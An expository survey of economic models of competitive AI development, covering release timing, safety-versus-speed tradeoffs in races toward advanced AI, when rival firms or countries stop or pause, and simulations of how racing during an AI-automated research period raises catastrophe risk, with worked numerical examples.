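Two laboratories can each release the same product. Because computing power is getting cheaper, a release costs $24 million in month 2, $19 million in month 3, $16 million in month 4 and $15 million in month 5. A laboratory earns $4 million a month while it is alone on the market and $2 million a month once both have released. The second to release does best in month 4, since waiting until month 5 would save $1 million but forgo $2 million in earnings. The first would choose month 3 if it were sure the other would not release before it. By month 4 it would have paid $19 million and earned $4 million, leaving it $15 million down, while the other laboratory would pay $16 million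 to release. Both earn the same from then on, so the first stays $1 million ahead.

Being first is therefore worth $1 million, so the other laboratory would rather release a day before month 3 than wait for month 4. The first can respond by releasing a day before that. This continues until month 2, when the first laboratory has the market to itself for two months, earns $8 million, pays $24 million and loses $16 million, the same as the second. In Haddock's example of the western farm, competition used up all the value the land would have added, but here it uses up only the advantage of being first, because the second laboratory still gets its share of the market. Users also get the product a month sooner, and if that is worth more than $1 million to them, the rush is good for society.

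### Releasing a product that may be unsafe

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds a reason to wait. Two firms each have a finished AI product that may be unsafe, and they have two periods in which to sell it. A firm that releases immediately finds out whether its product is safe, and withdraws it after one period if it isn't. A firm that waits can spend the first period on tests, which never flag a safe product as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other firm enters. The two products are likely to share flaws, because AI developers use similar methods.

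Suppose a market earns $100 million a period, and an unsafe product that serves all of it costs its maker $100 million in liability. If a product has a 52 percent chance of being unsafe, releasing it untested loses $4 million on average (48 minus 52). Suppose for now that tests are perfect. Two firms that coordinated to maximize their joint profit would both wait.

Now suppose that the products are either both safe or both unsafe, and that an early firm keeps 60 percent of the later market instead of 50. The extra ten points are worth $10 million if the products are safe, or $4.8 million on average. That exceeds the $4 million loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Each then expects to earn $22 million, although each would expect $24 million if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

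With perfect tests, the outcome depends on how the gain from pre-emption compares with the expected loss from an untested release:

- If the gain is larger than the loss, both firms release early.
- If it is between half the loss and the whole of it, they may both release early or both wait. Each wants to go early only if the other does, because two firms on the market share the loss.
- If it is less than half the loss, both wait.

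If an early firm's share is 55 percent instead of 60, the gain is $2.4 million and the firms are in the middle range, where fear of missing out is enough to start a rush. They are also in this range if the share is 60 percent but the two products' flaws are unrelated. Both products are then safe only 23 percent of the time, and a firm gains nothing by starting early if its rival's product fails testing. Similar technology therefore makes a rush more likely when tests are good.

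When tests are poor, similar technology can have the opposite effect, because a firm can learn about its own product by watching its rival's. Suppose tests catch only 80 percent of unsafe products, each product has a 59 percent chance of being unsafe, the products share all their flaws, and an early firm again keeps 60 percent of the later market. The firms' expected profits, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

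| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---:|---:|
| A releases early | A 11.5, B 11.5 | A 6.6, B 16.4 |
| A waits | A 16.4, B 6.6 | A 9.9, B 9.9 |

The firms together earn $23 million if at least one releases early, and under $20 million if neither does. But each would rather learn from the other's early release than release early itself, so both wait. Releasing first is worthwhile only if the early firm keeps more than 68 percent of the later market. Choi and colleagues find that firms can wait too long even when their products have nothing in common, because a firm that waits may get the whole market if its rival fails.

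In these examples, the firms wait too long only by the standard of their own joint profit. Early release raises the chance of damage from about 21 percent to 59 percent, because nobody has tested the products. Early release is better for society only if the damage is less than about 1.1 times what the product is worth to everyone in one period. Choi and colleagues prove that when the possible damage is large and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early. Under those conditions, free-riding on a rival's experience benefits the public, and a race to the bottom harms both the public and the firms.

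The percentages in these examples are high because the liability is only one period's profit. If it were nine periods' profit, an untested release would lose money at any risk above 10 percent. But liability equal to the full damage would make a firm too cautious, because the firm doesn't receive the full benefit. Choi and colleagues show that for a single firm, the right liability is the same fraction of the damage as the firm's profit is of the total benefit, so a firm that keeps a fifth of the benefit should pay for a fifth of the damage. This rule also corrects the joint incentive of two firms, but not their rush to be first, so Choi and colleagues also suggest support for open-weight models, wider access to computing power for academic researchers, and direct regulation of risky releases.

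The practical value of an early release is uncertain. Choi and colleagues expect a large advantage from user data, from using one model to build the next, and from the trouble of switching. The quick turnover on OpenRouter suggests a smaller advantage, although a rush driven by fear of missing out requires only half as large an advantage.

The model also assumes that a firm can stop the damage from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. If it can't, the firm that releases first learns nothing it can use, and its only remaining reasons to release without testing are immediate profit and beating its rival to market.

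## Theory of races in which all share the risk of catastrophe

Many AI researchers fear a failure that withdrawing the system could not undo and that would ruin everyone, including laboratories that did not cause it. In a race under that threat, a developer can lose the prize to a rival or be ruined by a failure the rival causes.

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1942, when some feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Compton later set the acceptable risk at about three in a million, and the project continued because the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists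 had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test later released two and a half times the calculated energy, because its designers had misjudged one of the ingredients.

### Trading safety for speed

Many later models start from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In its model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance wins and builds the AI system. If the winner's safety is 0.7, the system has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

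Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and both think losing is as bad as a disaster. If they know each other's capabilities, the weaker team is willing to give up all its safety to win, so the stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.1, it builds a system that fails 90 percent of the time. The average lead is a third, so the average risk is 67 percent. With five teams, the average lead is a sixth and the risk is 83 percent.

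If the two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of catastrophe is only 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams can become more dangerous as they learn more about one another.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that this conclusion depends on how decisive the race is. In the original model, the slightest edge in performance guarantees victory. If an edge only improves the odds of winning, revealing capabilities has two opposite effects: teams that turn out to be far apart compete less, while teams that turn out to be close cut more corners on safety. In a moderately decisive race the first effect is often larger, so openness makes the race safer on average. This result gives little reassurance about the leading closed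 laboratories, which already know that their capabilities are similar.

In Emery and colleagues' model, the losers' systems also contribute to the risk of catastrophe. Under plausible assumptions this raises the risk, partly because teams that are behind tend to be the least careful. Each team also has less reason to be careful when the overall risk depends partly on the other teams.

### More firms and a prize not worth having

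Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. They find that dividing the same total resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed.

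An invented example with these features shows why. The winner gets a prize worth 100, and every firm loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources firms put into speed. The chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of the winner's own resources that it put into speed, so a winner that put in a quarter has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. If we ignore delay, the firms settle on the following choices.

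| Firms | Resources spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

A firm that spends more on speed sometimes wins in a rival's place. This gives the firm a chance at the prize while barely increasing the danger to humanity, because the rival's system would have been about as risky. A firm loses to a rival half the time in a race between two firms and nine times out of ten in a race among ten, so with more firms, each has more rival victories it could take by speeding up.

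With more than three firms, each would be better off if nobody ever built AGI. They race anyway, because a firm that dropped out would still face the danger from the others. If one of five firms dropped out, it would expect to lose about 29 instead of 14. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size in their own model, above which firms race toward something that has negative expected value for them. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

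A common rule could help all five firms. If each had to spend no more than 10 percent of its resources on speed, each would expect to gain 8 instead of losing 14. But a firm that adopted this limit alone would expect to lose 20. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this could explain why companies that are racing also ask for regulation. This explanation doesn't require the companies to care about the public, whose losses are not included in the table.

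When firms discount the future, more resources can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of firms. In the example, firms with so few resources that AGI is very far off spend about 25 percent on speed, however many of them there are. More resources bring AGI closer and move that figure toward the ones in the table, which are 20 percent with two firms and 29 percent with five. As in Vickers's patent races, a winner gives up whatever it expected from staying in the race. Two firms expect a gain from the race, so they have less reason to end it quickly when that gain is near, while five firms expect a loss and have more reason to hurry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of resources on risk changes direction at exactly the critical market size. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with very few firms.

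In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, adding competitors beyond the first two can make a race less reckless. Every firm releases a product, and a catastrophe happens if the least restrained product crosses an unknown threshold. A firm that is more careful than its rivals falls behind without making anyone safer, so all firms end up equally careless. But a firm that is less careful than the rest increases the danger, and a small edge is less likely to win against many rivals. Under Polborn's formula, two is the worst number of competitors if they value victory less than they fear catastrophe. If they value victory more, adding a third makes things worse.

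The two models have different implications for mergers because they differ in whose carelessness creates the danger. In the example based on the newer paper, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a firm that displaces an equally careless rival adds little to it. In Polborn's model, the danger depends on the most reckless firm, whether or not that firm wins.

### How far two firms go before they stop

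These models have a single choice and no time dimension. Fudenberg and Koh instead ask when two firms would stop developing their technology. Each firm's technology improves steadily until the firm stops for good, after which the firm keeps earning from what it has already built. There is a hazard of catastrophe only while at least one firm continues, and it depends on the more advanced of the two technologies.

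Suppose a firm's rival has stopped. By continuing for a short time $d$, the firm raises its future profits by a fraction $gd$, where $g$ is the proportional growth in profit from its own progress. It also takes a risk $\lambda d$ of losing everything, where $\lambda$ is the hazard. It should continue as long as

$$g>\lambda$$

The discount rate does not matter here, because the firm goes on earning its current profit while it develops.

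If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends between two bounds. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level as its own, and the lower bound is where it would stop if its rival had never advanced.

In this example, a month of a firm's own progress raises its profit by 2 percent, and a month of its rival's progress lowers it by 1 percent. The hazard starts at 0.5 percent a month and doubles every six months. The middle columns show how one more month of development changes the firm's value, using the rates on each date.

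| Month | Hazard | If only this firm continues | If both continue | Chance of catastrophe so far |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.5% | +1.5% | +0.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.0% | +1.0% | 0% | 4% |
| 9 | 1.4% | +0.6% | −0.4% | 8% |
| 12 | 2.0% | 0% | −1.0% | 12% |
| 15 | 2.8% | −0.8% | −1.8% | 18% |

Two firms acting together would stop after six months, but two rivals continue for twelve. If one rival stopped at six months, the other would still gain from continuing, so the first would lose business and remain in danger. At twelve months, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go on. The two bounds coincide here because a firm's progress is worth 2 percent a month however far its rival has progressed.

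The second six months are pure loss for the firms and raise the chance of catastrophe from 4 percent to 12 percent. Fudenberg and Koh don't count customers' possible gains from better products or the added danger to the public, so society could want the firms to stop before or after month six.

The bounds differ if progress only moves customers from one firm to the other. Suppose the market is fixed and equally divided, and a one-month lead raises a firm's share from 50 to 51 percent. Its profit again grows by 2 percent a month at first, so the upper bound is still twelve months. Against a rival that never started, the firm would have about 60 percent of the market by month ten. Another month would then add only 1.6 percent to its profit, which equals the hazard at that point, so the lower bound is ten months. The two firms therefore take on a total risk of 9 to 12 percent, although a single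 owner of both would never have started, because each firm can gain business only at the other's expense.

### Stopping second

In practice, a firm may not find out for some time that a rival has stopped. Until it does, it keeps going, and the rival falls behind while the risk of catastrophe continues. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to stop first.

Suppose the hazard in the example has reached 3 percent a month and stays there, and the firms discount profits at 1.25 percent a month. If both stopped now, each would be worth 80 months of its current profit. If both raced until catastrophe struck, each would be worth 31 months of profit. If one stopped and its rival never did, the firm that stopped would be worth 19 months of profit.

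Now suppose that news of a stop takes two months on average to reach the other firm. A firm that stops first is worth 74 months of profit, because its rival will stop too when it hears. But if the rival has already stopped, a firm that continues until it hears the news is worth 78 months of profit. Each firm is therefore tempted to wait for the other to stop, although each month in which both wait costs each of them about 1.6 months of profit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news travels fast enough, the firms overshoot the upper bound by only a short time on average.

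Late news alone would keep both firms racing until the end only if the delay were very long. In this example, a 3 percent monthly hazard brings catastrophe after 33 months on average, and the average delay would have to exceed 80 months. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, the delay must be 15 times as long as the average time to catastrophe. A laboratory might hide a training run for months, but probably not for as long as either example requires.

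Distrust is more dangerous. Each firm may suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever the risk. With the same numbers and a two-month delay in news, both firms race until catastrophe if each sees less than a 21 percent chance that the other would ever be willing to stop. Instant news lowers this threshold only to 19 percent. If each puts the chance at 50 percent and both are in fact willing to stop, they race forever at most 7 percent of the time.

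Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can undermine an agreement to stop. Two firms might agree to stop on the same day, but each could secretly continue until it has confirmed that the other kept its word. The sooner confirmation comes, the less risky this cheating is. But faster news also makes it safer to stop first, since a willing rival will follow sooner.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, with time in years, suppose each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival would stop. An agreed stopping date can then work if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, the firms always race until catastrophe. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Partial improvements in monitoring could therefore do harm if trust is very low, although the hazard in this example is so high that catastrophe would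 come within a year on average.

The assumption that stopping is permanent probably matters most for AI. A laboratory that pauses usually keeps its staff, chips and data, and could start again within weeks, so its rivals would need to check continually that it is still paused. Fudenberg and Koh leave that problem for later work. Their model also assumes that the hazard ends when development does, which leaves out any danger from systems already in use.

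### When restraint is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a country would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In the paper's model, two countries each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

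In a simplified version with two equally capable countries, winning safely is worth 1. The chance of catastrophe depends only on whether the winner raced or paused, and is 15 percent if it raced and zero if it paused. When both countries make the same choice, each wins half the time. The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning, before a country does better by pausing.

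| Assumption | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---:|---:|
| A racer always beats a pauser, and the loser gets nothing | 2.3 | never |
| Same, but the loser gets 30% of the value of winning | 1.3 | never |
| Loser gets nothing, but a racer beats a pauser only 70% of the time | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| As in the first row, but a country that sees its rival race can do the same at once | any cost | never |

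In the first row, if a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning is good, each country will pause if it expects the other to, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Trust. If it would be less than 2.3 times as bad, both countries race (Preemption). A joint pause is easier to sustain when the prize for coming first is smaller, as in the second row, or when it is uncertain who will win, as in the third. Under that uncertainty, a country that pauses might still win, and would then do so safely. In the third row, if a catastrophe would be more than 2.8 times as bad as winning is good, each country pauses even if the other races.

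Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most likely when the countries are about equally capable. If one is well ahead, the leader may pause while the other sees a last chance to catch up, a case they call Subversion. They also argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. This would make a pause more likely only if governments come to share the concern and believe that other governments do too.

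The fourth row has the same prize and hazard as the first, but racing no longer benefits a country because the other responds by racing too. Each then has the same chance of winning as before, with an added risk of catastrophe.

### Why a larger catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, which corresponds to the "never" entries in the table. If the other country is racing and will beat a country that pauses, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent whether that country pauses or races. The expected loss from catastrophe is then the same either way, so it does not affect the decision. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

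If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, each country expects to lose 1.1 times the value of winning when both race. A country that pauses while the other races expects to lose 1.5 times that value, so both race. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy AI despite a negative expected value the "suicide region". The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected value falls but the incentive to go first remains.

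The harm from a catastrophe also cancels out of the last step for the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, since they would suffer it whether or not they took part. But those firms can still lower the risk a little by being more careful when they win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can lower the risk much more by stopping, because a rival that sees it stop may stop too. The harm cancels completely only if a player's own restraint has no effect on the risk.

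Tan assumes a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to deploy. RAND, an American research organization, has published a model of the earlier choice of whether to accelerate at all. As Tan summarizes it, mutual restraint can be stable in this model if the expected harm from uncontrolled AI exceeds the advantage of being first. RAND's report nevertheless suggests that incentives will continue to favor acceleration. The two models are compatible because, if catastrophe is bad enough, two countries in the first row of the table will pause if each expects the other to pause, and race if each expects the other to race.

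Tan proposes two ways to escape the suicide region. The winner could share the prize, which would make losing less bad, or a player that causes a catastrophe could owe damages. With two players, the liability must be twice the harm the catastrophe does to each, because both suffer it. Nobody could collect after a catastrophe that killed everyone, but Tan argues that the threat of liability would still deter developers because they can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable. The threat deters a developer only to the extent that it expects a court to remain afterward.

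Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race, since the prize would be as large as before. This follows if nobody's expectations change. But a disaster that frightened both sides could lead each to expect the other to pause, and these expectations determine which of the two outcomes in the first row occurs.

### When speed is worth the risk

The main worry in all of these models is too much speed. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds conditions under which developers should take more risks. In its model, careful developers work at a speed of 1, while careless ones work at a higher speed $s$ but lose everything they have won with probability $p$.

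Suppose that winning is worth far more than any income along the way. If everyone is careless, prizes arrive $s$ times as often, but only a fraction $1-p$ of them survive. Carelessness is therefore better for the developers as a group if $s(1-p)>1$, or

$$p<1-\frac{1}{s}$$

At a speed of 1.5, this means any risk below 33 percent.

Individual developers accept more risk than is best for society, because a careless developer always beats a careful one. A careful developer gets half a prize against another careful developer and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets half a prize against another careless developer and a whole prize against a careful one, and does so $s$ times as often, but it may lose everything. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, carelessness has the higher expected return when the risk of losing everything is below $1-1/(3s)$, or 78 percent.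 Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, because developers are careful anyway at higher risks and regulation would hold back useful work at lower ones.

They find the opposite problem in very long races. If the final prize is so distant that most income comes from small steps along the way, careful developers can dominate even when the risk is low enough that the group would do better by taking it.

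The 33 percent limit is far too high for a catastrophe that affects everyone. Han and colleagues find that their results hold if the developers in the race share the setback, but they do not count harm to people outside it. If each disaster also did the public harm worth nine times the prize, the limit would fall to 3.3 percent.

The formula also assumes that another equally large prize always follows, so a developer that finishes in two years instead of three earns 50 percent more per year. If there is only one prize, society gets it a year earlier. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that justifies a risk of at most about 5 percent, or half a percent if the public's losses also count.

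Competition over ordinary AI products can reasonably be described as a series of prizes, since laboratories go straight from one model to the next and a failed release rarely ends the business. For these products, the speed may well be worth some extra risk. The description fits the race to the first superintelligence poorly, because there may be no next round after a failure.

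## Simulations of the months when AI automates AI research

AI models now do part of the research that produces their successors. If they come to do nearly all of it, a month could bring as much progress and danger as a year did before. Nobody has data from such a period, so estimates of what a month would be worth come from simulations that depend heavily on a few assumed numbers.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

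The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

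METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. If so, AI adds about 0.8 months of progress, at the old pace, to every month at Anthropic. Other laboratories have similar tools, so they may be getting much of the same speed-up. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which makes sense if its lead depends partly on its research methods.

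OpenAI has measured how much work its researchers can hand over to AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents working without human help finished an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

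Models do worse when the task is to decide what is worth doing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and included some such tasks. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI capability useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found in October that models also failed to invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised.

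Twice the speed today also doesn't mean progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more research work, that work increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The middle step is the most doubtful, because experiments need computing power as well as labor. Anthropic's speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labor nearly useless, but the shortage could still matter later. Davidson therefore sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed, partly because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

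### How the takeoff period speeds up

Gan assumes that the loop works. In the model, capability $F$ rises from 0, when AI automates AI engineering, to 1, when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. It rises at the speed

$$\dot F=\phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

where $K$ is the laboratory's computing power, $x$ is the share of it that goes to research on capabilities, and $\phi(F)$ is how productive that research is with the help of a model of capability $F$. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and $\phi$ grows tenfold over the whole scale.

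A laboratory that puts half of its computing power into research spends about 11 of the 18 months on the first quarter of the scale, four on the second, two on the third and one on the last. The second half therefore takes about three months. Research moves 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. Better models make it 10 times as fast, and extra computing power multiplies that by 2.8. If better models didn't speed up research, the second half would still take only about seven of the 18 months.

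In these equations, a lead shrinks in time but grows in capability, so whether it compounds, as investors may be betting, depends on the measure. Suppose a laboratory enters the takeoff period a month before an identical rival. The rival takes each step with more computing power than the leader had, so it finishes only 11 days after the leader. But when the leader finishes, the rival is 11 percent of the capability scale behind, compared with 1.3 percent a month into the leader's takeoff. The leader's extra profit depends on how much it can do with that extra capability in a few days.

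### The value of a month

The danger also grows as takeoff proceeds. Gan takes its overall level from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is 75 percent if laboratories go through the takeoff period at full speed. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the scale. The chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent in the first month and, if none has happened by then, 48 percent in the last.

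Part of the hazard builds up with each month a model is in use. The rest comes from training more capable models, and depends on how much capability rises rather than how fast. Safety research lowers both parts at every later level of capability. In the baseline, each month of safety research removes about 8 percent of the future hazard.

Hazards add up over time, so Gan works with their sum, the cumulative hazard $H$. The chance of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$, so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an $H$ of 1.39. The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers $H$, a benefit that is lost by speeding up.

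When laboratories put half of their computing power into research, another month of delay lowers $H$ by 0.108 because they know more about safety at each level of capability. It also raises $H$ by 0.026 because they are exposed for longer to the danger of their existing models. The net reduction is about 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month. A reduction of this size would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Further months help less because there is less danger left to remove.

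This value depends on how productive safety research is. In the baseline, a year of it removes 64 percent of the danger ahead. Bostrom's timing tables mostly assumed 10 percent a year, and his scenario with a burst of progress reached 70 percent for only four months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, chose 64 percent so that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which is what the AI Futures Project expects of strict regulation. If safety research removed no danger, delay would only add exposure, and laboratories in the model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

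### Why racing laboratories refuse to wait

Three identical laboratories compete in the baseline. If there is no catastrophe, each ends up with a business worth $B$, and one of them also wins a prize worth $3B$, so each laboratory's expected payoff is $2B$.

A laboratory that finishes a month later than planned loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff to discounting. A month's head start improves a laboratory's odds against each rival by about 8 percent, so the delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. This reduces its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

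The delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but each laboratory contributes only a third of the industry's hazard. If it waits alone, the hazard falls by a third of what it would if all three waited. The month is therefore worth waiting for only if a third of its value is at least 2.75 percent, so the full value must be at least three times as high:

$$\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{discounting}}+\underbrace{0.50}_{\text{hazard externality}}+\underbrace{7.50}_{\text{contest for the prize}}=8.25\ \text{percent a month}$$

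Gan calls this the racing hurdle and rounds it to 8.3. The 0.50 arises because two thirds of the safety gained when a laboratory waits goes to its rivals. The 7.50 is business stealing, since the laboratory's extra chance of winning comes entirely from the other two laboratories.

Under a common rule, all three wait together. Nobody's chance of winning changes, and the hazard falls by the full value of the month, so waiting pays whenever that value is above 0.25 percent. The table shows where the laboratories end up in each case, and what happens if only one of the two extra pressures is present. (The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

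| | Hurdle per month | Computing power in research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with a common rule. The share of this increase attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 points, or 91 percent. Removing the hazard externality first leaves 27 points attributable to the contest, or 39 percent. The average over both orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two pressures multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it adds must be able to avoid three times as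 much hazard before it will give up any private gain, including its chance at the prize.

The 69-month plan is hard to take literally. It puts only 0.06 percent of computing power into research, so progress depends on total computing power growing almost 3,000-fold over nearly six years. Gan takes this growth as given, although laboratories buy many of their chips to do research. A plan that delays the end by at most a year seems more realistic. The best such plan puts 7.7 percent into research, takes 30 months and leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

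### What one laboratory can achieve alone

If one of the three laboratories cuts the share of its computing power that it uses for research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction when all three follow the same limit. If one laboratory cuts its share only to 10 percent, it achieves a similar fraction, 30 percent, of the reduction from a common 10 percent limit.

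In this case, the other two laboratories take about 20 months, while the restrained one takes 69 and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it is much more likely to survive. Each rival's expected payoff doubles. Under the common rule, each of the three laboratories would have an expected payoff more than three times as high as when they race.

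Better safety work also loses some of its effect in a race, because laboratories respond to lower risk by speeding up. If every laboratory had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research instead of 5, racing laboratories would raise the share they put into capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to audit safety but does not ask them to limit speed, to lower the risk without slowing the race.

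### Testing the assumptions

The 18 months is an input to this model. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, then fitted the contest so that they would choose to do so. The 8.3 percent is how strong the incentive to win would have to be, given the assumed danger. It is not evidence that the incentive is that strong. If the fitted contest were half as sensitive to head starts, the race would take 29 months, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If it were twice as sensitive, laboratories would put as much computing power as they could into research and finish in under 15 months.

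The 75 percent is a judgment, and Gan repeats the exercise with 25 percent. The table compares the two. (The rows on the contest's part of the hurdle, the head start, and the length of the takeoff period are calculated from Gan's formulas.)

| Assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Racing hurdle per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of it due to the contest | 7.5% | 1.0% |
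| Effect of a one-year head start on the odds against a rival | ×2.5 | ×1.1 |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At 25 percent, the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. The row on head starts shows that the same race speed can come from a market in which a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds by 2.5 or from one in which it hardly matters. Data on how much a head start earns could narrow this range, but so far they cover only leads of weeks or months in ordinary AI products.

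The method fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. The value of a month is then under 0.75 percent, so discounting and the hazard externality alone would make laboratories race faster than Gan assumed, which leaves none of the assumed speed to attribute to the contest. This is a serious limit because surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that those are overall estimates and that the risk of a takeoff at full speed should be higher.

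The method also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger into less time, so each month of waiting at a given level is more dangerous. With a nine-month takeoff, the exposure from an extra month rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent, while the gain from safety knowledge stays at about 11 percent. A laboratory whose rivals put half of their computing power into research would then do better to slow almost to a stop or race at full speed than to match them. Median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model put the takeoff period at 9 to 18 months, so the method fails for part of that range.

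The race persists in both cases. When Gan keeps the contest as strong as in the baseline and shortens the takeoff period to nine months, laboratories put 95 percent of their computing power into research and finish in seven months. Development is slower under a common rule than in a race in every case reported, but the difference in months, and how much of the haste is attributed to the contest, depend largely on the model's inputs.

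### What users and outsiders would add

The common rule in this model maximizes the three laboratories' combined earnings. A planner would also count what users gain from better AI and the harm from a catastrophe beyond the loss of the laboratories' own business.

Users would usually want the takeoff period to end sooner. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that when it ends, users get better models and may also get the computing power that research no longer needs. If all of that computing power can serve customers, users' share rises from 45 to 95 percent, which in Gan's valuation is worth 45 percent more services. Users gain much less from the period ending if the chips are suited to training but not to serving customers.

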